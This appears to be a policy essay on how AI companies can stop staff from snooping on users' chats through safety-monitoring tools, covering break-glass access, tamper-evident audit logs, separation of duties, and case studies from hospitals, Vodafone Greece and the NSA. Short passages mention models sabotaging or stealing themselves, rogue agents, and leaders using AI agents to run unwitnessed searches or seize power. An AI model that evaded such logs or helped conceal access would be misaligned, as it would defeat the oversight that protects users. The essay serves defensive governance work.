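OpenAI's staff had read the conversations about eight months before the attack, and they disagreed about what to do. Nothing in these reports suggests that access controls slowed anyone down, so the case is poor evidence that reviewers need broader access.

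The case does show the possible drawbacks of very strict limits. A rule that only one reviewer may see a flagged conversation would have prevented most of the people who discussed this one from seeing it, including some who wanted to call the police. If OpenAI had deleted everything after 30 days, with no exception for flagged accounts, it might have had nothing to give investigators in February.

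OpenAI told the Canadian government in late February that it had since made its criteria for contacting the police more flexible, set up a direct contact with Canadian police, and brought in mental health and behavioural experts to help assess difficult cases. It said it would have reported the attacker's account under the new rules. The attacker had opened a second account, and OpenAI promised to get better at finding banned users who return.

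These changes seem reasonable, but they will probably require staff to read more private conversations. A reviewer who has to decide whether a vague threat is serious needs more of the user's history than one who looks only for a definite plan. Finding a banned user's new account also means comparing many accounts, most of which belong to other people.

### Break-glass access

Break-glass access is the usual way to handle emergencies. Suppose the man looking for his ex-wife writes at 3 a.m. that he has found her house and is driving there. The reviewer presses an emergency button and types a reason, and the software immediately opens the man's account details and history. It also alerts a manager and withdraws the access after a few hours. Someone checks the next day whether the emergency was real. The reviewer loses perhaps 20 seconds, which matters little even under a limit like the 30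 minutes OpenAI allows for ruling out a false alarm from its own agents.

Hospitals have long used this method, because a doctor may need the records of an unconscious patient whom nobody expected, but it can fail through overuse. Lillian Røstad and Ole Edsberg studied a month of access logs from a Norwegian hospital system in 2006 and concluded that staff used the exception too often for it to count as one. Staff had used it for 54 percent of the 99,352 patients whose records they opened, and 43 percent of the 12,258 users had invoked it.

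Nobody can properly review that much emergency access, so a nurse who used it to look up a neighbour would have been unlikely to be caught. Even if staff had used the exception only once for each of those patients, reviewers would have had about 53,650 uses to check each month. At two minutes each, that would take almost 1,800 hours, or about 224 eight-hour shifts.

Most of those users were presumably not snooping. The ordinary permissions probably didn't fit how hospital staff work, since patients move between wards and doctors cover for one another. Frequent use of break-glass access is often a sign that the ordinary rules are too tight, and telling staff to use it less won't fix those rules.

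The FBI's experience suggests that heavy use of emergency exceptions isn't inevitable. Its staff can skip prior approval if a search might help prevent death or serious injury, but ODNI reports that none of the 3,486 batch searches in 2025 used an emergency exception. This may be partly because FBI staff fear punishment, and a reviewer who is too afraid to use an exception in a real emergency is also a problem.

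An AI company can make overuse less harmful by limiting what the button gives access to. In the example, the reviewer needs the man's account and perhaps a way to warn his ex-wife, but doesn't need to search for anyone by name. The company could also track how often each team uses the button. Someone can read every entry if reviewers use it for one case in a thousand, but if they use it for one in five, the company should find out what they keep needing and add it to their ordinary access.

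## Recording and checking every access

Break-glass access is safe only if someone checks it afterwards, using a reliable record. Ordinary access needs the same check, because a reviewer may have permission to open a conversation but no good reason to. An audit trail can't stop a reviewer from reading his ex-wife's chats, but it may deter him if he expects someone to notice.

### What to record

A hospital's audit trail records who opened which patient's file, when, and what they did, according to *Opportunities to use electronic health record audit logs to improve cancer care*. An auditor can use it to list every file that one employee opened, or everyone who opened one patient's file. *eHealth Cloud Security Challenges* also mentions failed logins.

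An AI company would need to record more, mainly because its staff may be able to search the text of conversations and change the monitoring. The table is inferred from the misuses that such access makes possible.

| Event | What the entry should include | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a conversation | Person, account, time, case number | Reading chats with no open case |
| Searching | Exact search terms and number of results, even if zero | Looking for someone by name |
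| Exporting | Number of conversations and where they went | Copying data before starting a new job |
| Changing the monitor | Old and new settings, and who approved the change | Exempting a friend's account from scoring |
| Using an AI agent | Who instructed it and what it read | Reading records through an agent that has wider access |
| Reading the audit trail | The same details as for a conversation | Checking whether anyone has noticed |

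The log should include searches that return nothing, which are easy to leave out because the person has read nobody's data. If a reviewer searches for his ex-wife's email address and finds no account, he has still learned that she doesn't use the chatbot under that address. He may try another address the next week, and the record of his first search is the earliest warning the company will get.

It is just as important to log the old settings. If the log shows only that someone set a threshold to 0.9, an auditor can't tell whether the change hid anything. If the log also shows that the threshold was 0.6 the day before and went back to 0.6 the day after, somebody should explain what happened in between.

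It is safer to record every access at the point where the data leaves storage than inside a reviewer's tool. A log inside the tool would miss an engineer who copied the database without opening the tool. The FBI had a similar problem when its participants filter ran searches that its main system did not count as searches.

### How a hash chain works

An insider who can edit the audit trail can remove the entry that incriminates them. A hash chain makes this kind of editing detectable. It uses a hash function, H, which turns text of any length into a short value that almost certainly changes if the text does. The log stores one such value with each entry:

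h_i = H(h_{i−1} || entry_i)

The || sign joins two pieces of text. Each value therefore depends on the current entry and, through the previous value, on every earlier entry.

Real hash functions involve too much arithmetic to do by hand, so this example uses a toy one. It joins the previous two-digit value to a two-digit account number, divides by 97 and keeps the remainder. The starting value is 50, and a reviewer opens accounts 12, 57 and 31.

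| Entry | Account opened | Number to divide by 97 | Stored value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 5012 | 65 |
| 2 | 57 | 6557 | 58 |
| 3 | 31 | 5831 | 11 |

Account 57 belongs to the reviewer's ex-wife, so he changes the second entry to 24. Anyone who checks the chain now divides 6524 by 97 and gets a remainder of 25, but the stored value is still 58. If he changes the 58 to 25, the second entry passes but the third fails, because 2531 divided by 97 leaves a remainder of 9 and the log still has 11.

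An administrator who can edit the whole log can also change the 11 to a 9. The stored values are then 65, 25 and 9, and every check succeeds. In a real log with a million later entries, a computer could recalculate all the stored values in seconds.

The solution is to keep a copy of the latest value somewhere the administrator can't reach. If an outside auditor has written down 11, the auditor can tell that the rebuilt chain ending in 9 is false. The value is tiny and reveals almost nothing about the entries, so a company can give it to several people or even publish it. In the 1990s a company called Surety began printing similar values for its customers' documents in the classified ads of The New York Times.

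Entries made since the last outside copy have no such protection. If a company sends the value to its auditor every midnight, a reviewer who snoops at 2 p.m. has ten hours to persuade an administrator to help.

The toy function has only 97 possible results, so a forger could quickly find a false entry that leaves the right remainder. Modern hash functions are designed to have so many possible results that searching for a match should be hopeless.

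### Checking a large log cheaply

To check a chain, an auditor has to recalculate every value between two points, which becomes slow in a large log. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) designed a method based on Merkle trees that requires much less computation.

Suppose the log has four entries. The software hashes each entry, then hashes the first two hashes together and the last two together. It hashes those two results into a single value called the root, and the auditor keeps a copy. To prove that the third entry is in the log, the company sends that entry, the hash of the fourth, and the combined hash of the first two. The auditor can calculate the root from these and compare it with the copy.

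Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof. A proof takes about 20 hashes for a log of a million events and about 27 for 80 million. Crosby and Wallach found that their prototype could prove an event's presence in a log of 80 million events with about 3 kilobytes of data, whereas a chain might need 800 megabytes.

Their design can also prove that a newer root covers the same earlier entries as an older one, so an auditor knows that the company has only added entries. Nordberg (2014) pointed out in *Auditable logs?* that Certificate Transparency, a public record of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, relies on the same kind of tree.

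The prototype recorded 1,750 events a second on one processor core, or about 150 million a day, so computing costs are not a good reason for an AI company to go without such a log.

Crosby and Wallach warn that tampering will go undiscovered in entries that no one audits, and they assume that at least one auditor is incorruptible. The tree also protects only the entries that reach it, so the log will pass every check even if a program opens a conversation without writing an entry.

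### Snooping in hospitals

Hospitals have the best evidence on how audit trails work in practice. Thousands of staff need quick access to sensitive records, and some patients are celebrities or the staff's own neighbours and colleagues.

In March 2008, the medical centre of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) moved to fire at least 13 employees for looking at Britney Spears's records. Another employee, Lawanda Jackson, had read the actress Farrah Fawcett's file and sold information to the National Enquirer. Fawcett told the Los Angeles Times that when her cancer came back, she set a trap by keeping the news from almost everyone except her doctor, and that the tabloid had it within days.

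An earlier UCLA case shows how much one person can read before anyone stops them. In October 2003 a researcher, Huping Zhou, learned that UCLA planned to dismiss him. That night he read the medical records of his supervisor and other colleagues. Over three weeks he used the patient records system 323 times, mostly to look at celebrities' records. The logs of his activity later helped prosecutors, and in 2010 a judge sentenced him to four months in prison. UCLA would have done better to restrict his access when it gave him notice.

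UCLA agreed in 2011 to pay $865,500 to settle a federal investigation into snooping on celebrities and other patients between 2005 and 2008.

Ordinary patients need protection from snooping too, not just celebrities, whose files are an obvious place to look for it. At Yakima Valley Memorial Hospital in Washington State, 23 security guards in the emergency department used their own logins to read the records of 419 people without a job-related reason. They could see addresses, insurance details and some notes about treatment, according to *Yakima Valley Memorial Hospital in Washington settles breach that affected 419 people* (2023), an announcement by HHS, the US health department.

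That is an average of about 18 patients per guard. Software that compares each employee with others in the same job might have missed this because so many of the guards were doing it. It was more useful to ask why security guards could open treatment notes at all.

The hospital paid $240,000 and agreed to two years of federal monitoring. HHS's *Yakima Valley Memorial Hospital Resolution Agreement and Corrective Action Plan* contains no admission of liability but requires the hospital to revise its rules so that only people and programs with access rights can reach the data. The hospital had reported the breach in February 2018, more than five years before the settlement.

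### Explaining accesses automatically

An auditor can save a lot of time by setting aside every access that has an obvious reason. *Explanation-Based Auditing* (Fabbri and LeFevre, 2011) tested this on a week of records from the University of Michigan Health System, covering about 4.5 million accesses by 12,000 users to the files of 124,000 patients.

The software looks for a connection between the patient and the employee elsewhere in the hospital's database. If Alice had an appointment with Dr. Dave, the appointment explains why he opened her file. The nurse who works with him has no appointment with Alice, so the software also groups staff who tend to open the same patients' files.

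It could explain more than 94 percent of accesses, but that would still leave up to 270,000 of the week's accesses unexplained, or almost 39,000 a day.

The 94 percent also makes the method look better at finding snooping than it is. Most accesses were by employees who had opened the same file before, and the software accepted the earlier access as enough to explain the new one. Among first-time accesses, simple rules about appointments, visits and documents explained only about 11 percent. Adding prescriptions, tests and the inferred groups raised this to roughly 73 percent.

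Fabbri and LeFevre tested the software on fake accesses rather than known snooping. They created the fake accesses by pairing random employees with random patients, who would rarely have any connection. Real snoops often choose people they know. A nurse who reads the file of a colleague treated on her own ward would probably have an explanation. *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection* (2026) lists the lack of validated metrics among the gaps in this early research.

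An AI company's software assigns flagged conversations to reviewers, which should make accesses easier to check. The company can match most accesses to an assignment without guessing who works with whom. Assignments would help much less in checking incident investigators, who choose what to open as they go.

### Warning staff by email

Some hospital staff stop snooping once they learn that someone has noticed. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) studied a large academic medical centre whose monitoring system flagged 444 employees between January and July 2018. All had opened, without permission, the records of patients they weren't treating.

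The hospital randomly chose 219 of them to receive an email that night. The email said that the hospital had identified the access and that unauthorised access is a privacy violation. The other 225 received no email, and the hospital disciplined nobody until the trial was over. Only 4 of the warned employees (2 percent) repeated the unauthorised access, compared with 90 of the others (40 percent).

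The difference is too large to be due to chance, though the trial covered only one hospital. The paper calls the trial nonrandomised but describes the selection as random, which makes the design hard to judge. Culbertson works for Protenus, a company that sells software to detect this kind of snooping. The trial also counted only the violations that the system caught, so some warned employees may have become more careful to avoid detection or asked a colleague to look at records for them.

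The employees who received no warning committed 326 further violations, and 313 of these involved the same patient as before. Fabbri and LeFevre's rule about repeat accesses would therefore have counted 96 percent of them as explained, provided the earlier access was in the log. An auditing system should accept an earlier access as an explanation only if that access was itself justified.

### How much is left for people to check

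Suppose an AI company records a million accesses a day and its software can explain 99 percent of them. People would have to check the other 10,000. At three minutes each, this would take about 63 eight-hour shifts a day, as many as the queue of flagged conversations required in the earlier example.

Suppose five of the million accesses are snooping, and all five are among the unexplained ones. Reviewers would have to check 2,000 accesses for each case they found. If the company checked only 200 a day, chosen at random, someone who snooped once would have a 2 percent chance of being checked. Someone who did it on 50 different days would have about a 64 percent chance of being checked at least once, though the reviewer might still accept a plausible excuse.

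Better software could explain 99.9 percent of accesses, which would leave 1,000 to review, or about six shifts of work. But loosening the rules to reach that figure would also mark more snooping as explained.

An AI company could send all 10,000 people an automatic email like the hospital's at almost no cost, but 9,995 of them would be innocent, and its staff would soon learn to delete the emails. The hospital, by contrast, later confirmed that every access it flagged was a violation.

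Checking the most suspicious accesses first would make more sense. Warning signs include an employee opening the same account over several weeks without a case, or starting to read widely after a dismissal notice, as Zhou did. This still requires enough people to read the alerts, and Uber abandoned its automated monitoring of staff access within months. Any company also has to decide who checks the people reading the alerts.

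### The Athens phone taps

In 2004 and 2005, intruders tapped more than 100 mobile phones on Vodafone's network in Greece, including the prime minister's. They used functions that Ericsson had built into the network's telephone exchanges for lawful wiretaps. Two Greek computer scientists, Vassilis Prevelakis and Diomidis Spinellis, reconstructed the affair in 2007.

Ericsson's system had one component that copied calls inside the exchange and another that managed the taps. Staff were supposed to order taps through the second component, which kept a record that the company could compare with its legal authorisations. Vodafone had received the first component in a software upgrade but had not bought the second, so its exchanges could tap phones but lacked the function designed to show who had ordered each tap.

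The intruders installed software that operated the tapping component directly. They also altered the exchange so that typing a certain command followed by six spaces switched off its transaction log and the alarm that would have revealed the log was off. A hash chain would not have exposed the commands entered while the log was off, because the exchange never recorded them.

Ericsson discovered the intruders' software by accident in March 2005, while investigating a fault with text messages that an update to the software had caused in January. Vodafone removed the software within days, which probably warned the intruders before the authorities could trace the phones receiving the calls.

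Investigators then found that much of the evidence was gone. The exchanges kept their logs for only five days because storage space was limited. Vodafone had thrown away the visitors' books under its normal retention rules. In July 2005 it upgraded two of the three servers that staff used to reach the exchange management system. The upgrade wiped those servers' access logs, and Vodafone had kept no backups. The intruders' identity remains disputed, and it is not known whether an insider helped them.

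An AI company could repeat Vodafone's mistake if it rushed to launch a tool for searching conversations before building the audit trail. No public evidence suggests that any company has done this, but rapid expansion of safety monitoring makes the mistake easier to make.

### Proving that nobody looked

Sometimes a company needs to show that its staff did not open a record. Anthropic needed to do this in September 2026, after it announced that 950 Claude agents had worked for 21 hours and found a pattern around a known enzyme. The pattern resembled the one that led to CRISPR gene editing.

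Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist who had worked on similar systems at the University of Copenhagen, called Anthropic's CRISPR-like discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work his team had shared with Claude. He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested, according to Hunt's CNN story, *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026). But he had wondered whether Anthropic's team had learned from his chats, and he decided to stop using Claude, according to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026).

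Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team could not access them. The reply appeared in a New York Times story that The Irish Times ran as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

Both statements may well be true, but outsiders had only Anthropic's word for them, and Mestre had no access record to check. "Could not access" might mean that software blocked the biologists or just that company rules prohibited access.

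OpenAI faced a similar dispute over its solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Ferreira's *OpenAI solution for the Navier-Stokes problem overshadowed by plagiarism controversy* (2026) reports that a researcher claimed his work with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had influenced the company's direction. OpenAI said its own investigation had confirmed that recent Codex activity by the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and his collaborator could not have affected the model or the result. Neither Buckmaster nor Mestre claimed to have proof, according to Research POP's *Could your chatbot reveal a research direction to a scientific rival?* (2026), which summarises a report in Science.

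A tamper-evident log could have made the companies' answers much easier to believe. Crosby and Wallach describe a log built as a tree, in which each branch carries a summary of the entries below it. The tree's hashes cover these summaries, so a company can prove that a branch contains nothing relevant without revealing its contents. An auditor could ask for every recorded access to Mestre's chats and get a provably complete list, even if it was empty.

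The company would still have to show that nobody could read the chats without creating a log entry. Confidential computing could help by letting the company keep the text in a sealed environment and prove to outsiders that the software inside writes an entry before it shows anyone a conversation. That would be much harder than publishing a hash every night, and would probably require rebuilding a lot of internal tools.

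Recording every access would also require deciding what counts as access. In *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), OpenAI staff and a Duke University economist analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 scientists, partly to learn how they develop research questions. If software read the messages, a record of the people who opened conversations might not include the study.

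Nothing suggests that OpenAI used this study to choose its own research projects. But Research POP raises the possibility that combined data could reveal which scientific problems attract attention or seem close to a solution, especially in a field with few researchers. A scientist worried about this would need the access record to cover automated analysis too, including who saw the results.

### Access records that customers can see

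Some cloud providers already let business customers see when the provider's staff touch their data. Their documentation describes services along these lines.

| Service | What the customer gets | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Google Access Transparency | A log with the time, the action, the reason and the employee's location | No employee names, and no entries that the law forbids Google to disclose |
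| Microsoft Customer Lockbox | A request to approve or reject before a support engineer can open the customer's data | Some emergencies and legal demands |

Google also sells an approval feature similar to Microsoft's, though waiting for approval can delay urgent support.

Both services let the customer, who has a reason to care, review the provider's accesses. If Google's log lists a support request as the reason for an access, the customer knows whether it made one, while a reviewer inside Google would have to look this up. But the provider writes the entries, so the customer has to trust that none are missing.

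AI companies don't appear to offer anything similar to users of consumer chatbots. A notice could be as simple as "A safety reviewer opened two of your conversations on 4 May." Most people could do little with it, but a woman whose ex-husband works at the company might have good reason to ask for the reviewer's name.

Such notices would alarm many innocent people, since reviewers in the earlier example opened about 10,000 harmless conversations every day. The notices would also warn a fraudster to move to another account. The company could delay notices until it had closed the case, and give outside auditors the entries it had to keep secret for longer.

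### What two European courts decided

In *I v. Finland* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights considered the case of a nurse with HIV who was treated at the public hospital where she worked. She suspected that colleagues had read her file. The hospital couldn't tell her who had opened it, because its system kept only the five most recent consultations, listed departments rather than people, and deleted even this once the file returned to the archive.

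The Finnish courts rejected her claim for compensation because she couldn't prove that anyone had looked at her file. The human rights court ruled unanimously that Finland had violated her right to respect for private life. It found that the Finnish courts had ignored the hospital's poor records when they asked her for proof, and that she would have been in a better position if the hospital had restricted access or logged everyone who opened her file.

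The ruling bound Finland, not private companies, but its reasoning applies well to chatbot users. Without a proper log, a victim of snooping has to prove something that only the company could have recorded.

In *Pankki S* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice dealt with a bank that did have logs. An employee of the Finnish bank, who was also a customer, discovered that colleagues had looked at his data in 2013. When he asked for their names in 2018, after losing his job there, the bank explained that it had been checking for a possible conflict of interest but refused to name them.

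The court ruled that the GDPR generally entitled him to know when the bank had consulted his data and why. The regulation did not entitle him to the names of employees who had acted on the bank's instructions, unless he needed the names to exercise his rights effectively and the bank took the employees' rights into account. An employee who snoops on their own initiative presumably has a weaker claim to anonymity, but the ruling did not settle this.

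A chatbot user in the EU could rely on the ruling to ask when staff had opened their conversations, though the GDPR allows exceptions, such as protecting a criminal investigation. If the company's log contained only the reviewer's own statement that the purpose was "safety", the user would learn little. The answer would be more useful if the company had matched each access to a case at the time of the access.

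### The audit trail as a target

An audit trail contains private information even if it includes no text from the conversations. An entry showing that the child safety team opened someone's account could ruin that person's reputation, even if the classifier had only flagged a parent's question about a rash. The recorded search terms may include the names of victims and suspects. An insider who could read the trail could also find out whether the company was investigating a friend.

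Access logs also reveal how staff work. *Opportunities to use electronic health record audit logs to improve cancer care* recommends using hospital logs to study how clinicians work. Similar logs at an AI company could show when a reviewer takes breaks and how long they spend on upsetting conversations, and a manager might use them to set quotas. Routine checks could use codes in place of staff names, as they can for users.

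Deleting the logs quickly would protect all these people, but it would also destroy evidence against snoops. Vodafone's five days were clearly too short. The NSA employee who looked up his girlfriend's number in 2004 did not report it until 2011, so even a company that kept its logs for five years would have deleted the evidence by then.

A company can reduce this conflict by keeping different entries for different periods. It could delete most routine entries after, say, two years, and keep records of searches by name, exports and changes to the monitor for ten years. With Crosby and Wallach's tree, the company can delete entries selectively and prove that it removed only those its agreed rules allowed.

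## Dividing authority so that no one can abuse and conceal

Someone has to decide which log entries a company deletes, and a tamper-evident log can't stop that person from choosing a rule that deletes the records of their own searches. Separation of duties is meant to solve this by giving different people the power to act and the power to hide the act.

NIST, the US agency for technical standards, lists separation of duties as control AC-5 in SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls. An organisation must identify which duties to keep apart and set access rights to match. The aim is to reduce "malevolent activity without collusion", so the control offers little protection against two people who work together. In one NIST example directly relevant to AI companies, the security staff who administer access control should not also administer the audit. Someone who did both could give themselves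 permission to open a conversation, read it, and delete the log entry.

NIST also warns that violations of separation of duties can span several systems. An engineer might have one permission in the reviewers' tool and another in log storage that are each harmless alone but together let her read a chat and delete the record of it. A company that checked each system separately would miss the problem.

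Another group of controls, AU-9, protects the audit records, for example by keeping them on a separate system. Under AU-9(5), two authorised people must approve moving or deleting the records an organisation has chosen to protect, according to Tenable's *Dual Authorization*. Federal agencies have to follow the catalogue, but an AI company can mostly choose which controls to adopt.

### Who should do what

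The table is a proposal for applying the principle to safety monitoring, based on the abuses described earlier. It does not describe any company's arrangements.

| Task | Who might do it | Must be a different person from whoever | Must also have a different boss from whoever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a monitoring rule | Safety engineer | Reads results, grants exemptions | Approves the rule, holds the audit trail, investigates |
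| Approve the rule | Privacy lawyer | Reads results | Writes the rule, holds the audit trail, investigates |
| Read the results | Safety reviewer | Writes or approves rules, grants exemptions | Holds the audit trail, investigates |
| Grant exemptions | Privacy lawyer | Writes rules, reads results | Holds the audit trail, investigates |
| Hold the audit trail | Internal auditor | Investigates | Does any of the four tasks above |
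| Investigate complaints | Another internal auditor, or an outside law firm | Holds the audit trail | Does any of the first four tasks |

Suppose a reviewer wants to read his ex-wife's chats, but the software shows him only flagged conversations. He would need an engineer to write a rule that flags her chats, a lawyer in another department to approve it, and an auditor in a third department to hide the record. He might persuade one of them, but probably not all three.

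The scheme needs at least five people under three bosses. The engineer and the reviewer can work in the same department, and one lawyer can both approve rules and grant exemptions. A large AI company can easily staff this, but a start-up with 12 employees can't and would do better to store less data.

Engineers improve a classifier by looking at its mistakes, so stopping the people who write rules from reading the results is awkward. They could work from samples without names or account details, which would be enough to fix most errors. Investigators need limits too, since ByteDance's internal audit team tracked journalists. An investigator who wants to open a conversation should need permission from the department that approves rules.

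Under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy*, the Compliance, Legal, Employee Relations and Security teams handle reports of possible legal or policy violations. Having four teams helps when the complaint is about one of them. For instance, OpenAI's security staff reportedly run the tool that traces leaks, so a complaint about that tool should go to one of the other three teams.

### The NSA after Snowden

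System administrators can undermine any division of authority because installing updates, making backups and resetting passwords all require wide access. An administrator may be able to copy files while appearing to do routine maintenance.

Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor who had worked as a system administrator, gave journalists secret documents in 2013 to expose mass surveillance. The NSA told Congress in 2014 that Snowden had captured a colleague's password when the colleague typed it into Snowden's computer. Snowden has denied stealing passwords. If the NSA's account is right, he could have acted under his colleague's name. A rule that two people must approve an action fails if one of them knows the other's password, because that person can give both approvals.

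In June 2013, the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, told Congress that the agency was working on a two-person rule for its system administrators, who numbered about 1,000. In August he announced a plan to cut their number by about 90 percent.

In *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016), the Defense Department's inspector general assessed seven of the 40 security measures that the NSA adopted after the leak.

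| Measure | What the inspector general found |
|---|---|
| Tiered levels of access for administrators | Done |
| Counting administrators and removing access they didn't need | Done |
| Two-person control of data centres and machine rooms | Partly done |
| Two-stage login for administrators | Partly done; some high-risk users left out |
| Technology to monitor everyone with privileged access | Not fully done |
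| Fewer people with privileged access | Not achieved; the number kept rising |
| Fewer people allowed to copy data to removable media | Not achieved; the number kept rising |

The two-person control in this audit covered entry to rooms, so it couldn't stop an administrator from copying files at a desk. Physical security also had limited success. According to the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General, auditors saw unlocked server racks at three of the four sites they visited. The public version of the report is heavily redacted, as FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) notes, so outsiders can't tell how far the agency applied a two-person rule to administrators' commands.

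The NSA's attempt to reduce privileged access failed partly because the agency didn't know how many people had it. Officials had kept the list in a spreadsheet that they no longer had by the time of the audit. After the leak, they revoked some users' access and made them reapply. The agency then reported a reduction, although it couldn't document the original number. The list of people allowed to use removable media had become corrupted in the months before the leak.

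The NSA replied that it had needed to act urgently and that no set of measures could remove all risk from insiders. The inspector general accepted both points but still thought the agency should have planned how to measure its progress. In June 2015, the agency had told Congress that 34 of the 40 measures were complete. The audit found that it had reported some measures as complete when they were only partly done.

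This is discouraging evidence about an organisation with a large budget and an unusually strong reason to fix the problem, but it doesn't show that two-person rules fail where organisations fully apply them. An AI company could avoid some of the NSA's trouble fairly easily by keeping an up-to-date list of who holds each permission, which it needs in order to separate duties.

### When two approvers are no better than one

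Suppose an approver who reads every request carefully still misses 5 percent of the abusive ones. If two such approvers judge independently, both will miss 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 percent. But the second approver may see the first one's signature and approve without reading. If she does this for 95 percent of requests, she will pass an abusive one with probability 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or about 95 percent.

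They may also have the same boss. Suppose both read carefully, but the boss wants one in ten abusive requests to go through, and they obey. The share that gets through is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.0025, or about 10 percent.

| Arrangement | Abusive requests approved, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| One careful approver | 50 |
| Two careful, independent approvers | 2.5 |
| Two approvers, the second of whom approves 95 percent unread | 48 |
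| Two approvers who each approve 95 percent unread | 907 |
| Two careful approvers whose boss wants one in ten approved | 102 |

These numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them. A second approver who trusts the first adds almost nothing. If each relies on the other to do the reading, the company would be far better off with one approver who knew nobody else would check. In this example, two careful approvers who share a bad boss are also worse than one careful approver who doesn't have that boss.

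A company can detect lazy approval by mixing fake abusive requests in with the real ones. With 20 fake requests a year, someone who approves 95 percent of requests unread would approve about 19 of them, while a careful approver would approve about one. The same test won't reveal a boss's influence, because the boss has no interest in the fake requests and the approvers will correctly reject them. The only remedy is to choose approvers whose pay and promotion depend on someone other than the boss.

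### Executives who control every role

A chief executive oversees all three departments in the role table, can usually replace their heads, and can change the table itself. Peter Williams had a smaller version of this power at Trenchant, where he oversaw the person investigating the theft he had committed.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, addresses a much bigger danger than snooping: that a leader could use advanced AI to seize power. Past coups needed the cooperation of many people, any of whom might refuse or warn others. If AI systems can do those people's work, a leader who controls the systems may no longer need anyone's consent. The report therefore argues that an AI company should apply its rules against misuse to its most senior people too, and enforce them with logs and monitoring.

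An executive who wants to read a critic's chats today probably has to ask an engineer, who may refuse, resign or tell a journalist. If an AI agent with access to the logs can run the search instead, there is no human witness, and the search can stay hidden unless the system keeps a record that the executive can't delete.

One objection is that the executive also controls the records. An internal log does little good if the executive can fire its keeper for reading it. The company would need to send a copy, or at least the hashes that reveal tampering, to someone outside the company whom the executive can't dismiss.

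Monitoring leaders also gives power to whoever reads the records. J. Edgar Hoover ran the FBI for 48 years and kept files on politicians' private lives, which made it risky to challenge him. A full record of a chief executive's AI sessions might contain merger plans, legal advice and a list of people to dismiss. A dishonest security chief could use any of this for blackmail.

A company should log every time an executive, or someone acting for one, searches users' conversations or changes the monitor. Executives rarely need to do either, so the log would be short and would expose little of their work. Each entry should also name the person who asked for the search, since executives will mostly delegate such work. Executives' ordinary AI sessions are a different kind of record, which the company could keep sealed unless an outside investigator had a specific reason to open them.

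Evidence is useful only if someone can act on it. OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but nearly all the staff threatened to leave and he was back within five days. The dispute wasn't about snooping, but it showed that a board with the legal power to remove a chief executive may be unable to keep them out. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that follows OpenAI's restructuring, sees early warning signs that the nonprofit above the company isn't overseeing it closely enough. A board committee is still worth having because it gives employees and auditors someone other than the chief executive to report abuse to.

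### Outside checks in December 2026

Most outside checks on AI companies concern what models might do. Some also cover staff who steal or misuse models, but few would detect a reviewer who reads a neighbour's chats.

| Check | Who has to follow it | Covers staff who steal or misuse models? | Covers staff who spy through monitoring? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Six companies, voluntarily | Not explicitly | No |
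| EU Code of Practice | Companies that have signed it | Yes | No |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | Partly | No |
| Assessors inside OpenAI and Anthropic | Each company, by agreement | Not the main subject | No |
| Government evaluators inside companies | Nobody yet | Unclear | Unclear |
| Proposed risk reports on internal models | Nobody yet | Yes, in confidence | Mostly no |
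| SOC 2, a commercial security audit | Companies that choose it | Partly | Partly |

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), each company should have four layers: controls that monitor its models, an internal team that checks whether those controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from the other three. This separation of duties is sensible, but it applies to risks such as hacking and biological weapons.

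The companies have since agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). They also agreed to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027 and to aim for a board committee meeting by the same date. The pledges are voluntary, and there is no deadline for finishing an audit.

An auditor under the accord might still learn something useful about insiders, because anyone testing whether monitoring works should ask who can switch it off. But the auditor could approve a monitor that catches every rogue agent without asking which users' chats the staff had been reading.

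The EU's Code of Practice, which helps companies show that they comply with the AI Act, requires signatories to protect against insider threats, including theft or sabotage by the models themselves. They must also describe their security measures to the European AI Office. These provisions protect models, so a European whose chats an employee had read would have to rely on the GDPR instead. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025.

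SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and how they protect unreleased models from theft by insiders. The law defines catastrophic risks as incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Ordinary snooping would not meet that definition, however widespread it was. The law sets no minimum standard for a company's plan, but the company must follow what it publishes.

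Even that duty is hard to enforce. In September, the watchdog Midas Project said OpenAI might have broken the law by releasing new models without publishing risk assessments it had promised (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from members of the US Congress, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). A company would find it harder to dismiss or mislead a government evaluator than one it had hired. But if evaluators could search users' conversations, the state would gain a new way to look for its critics. Any such law should therefore let evaluators test models and inspect access records, but not search users' conversations.

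A SOC 2 audit is less ambitious but more relevant to snooping. An accounting firm examines a company's security controls, which normally include how it grants and removes staff access. OpenAI and Anthropic have both had SOC 2 audits of their business services. But the company chooses what the audit covers, and usually shows the full report only to customers who agree to keep it confidential.

### Keeping evidence about insiders confidential

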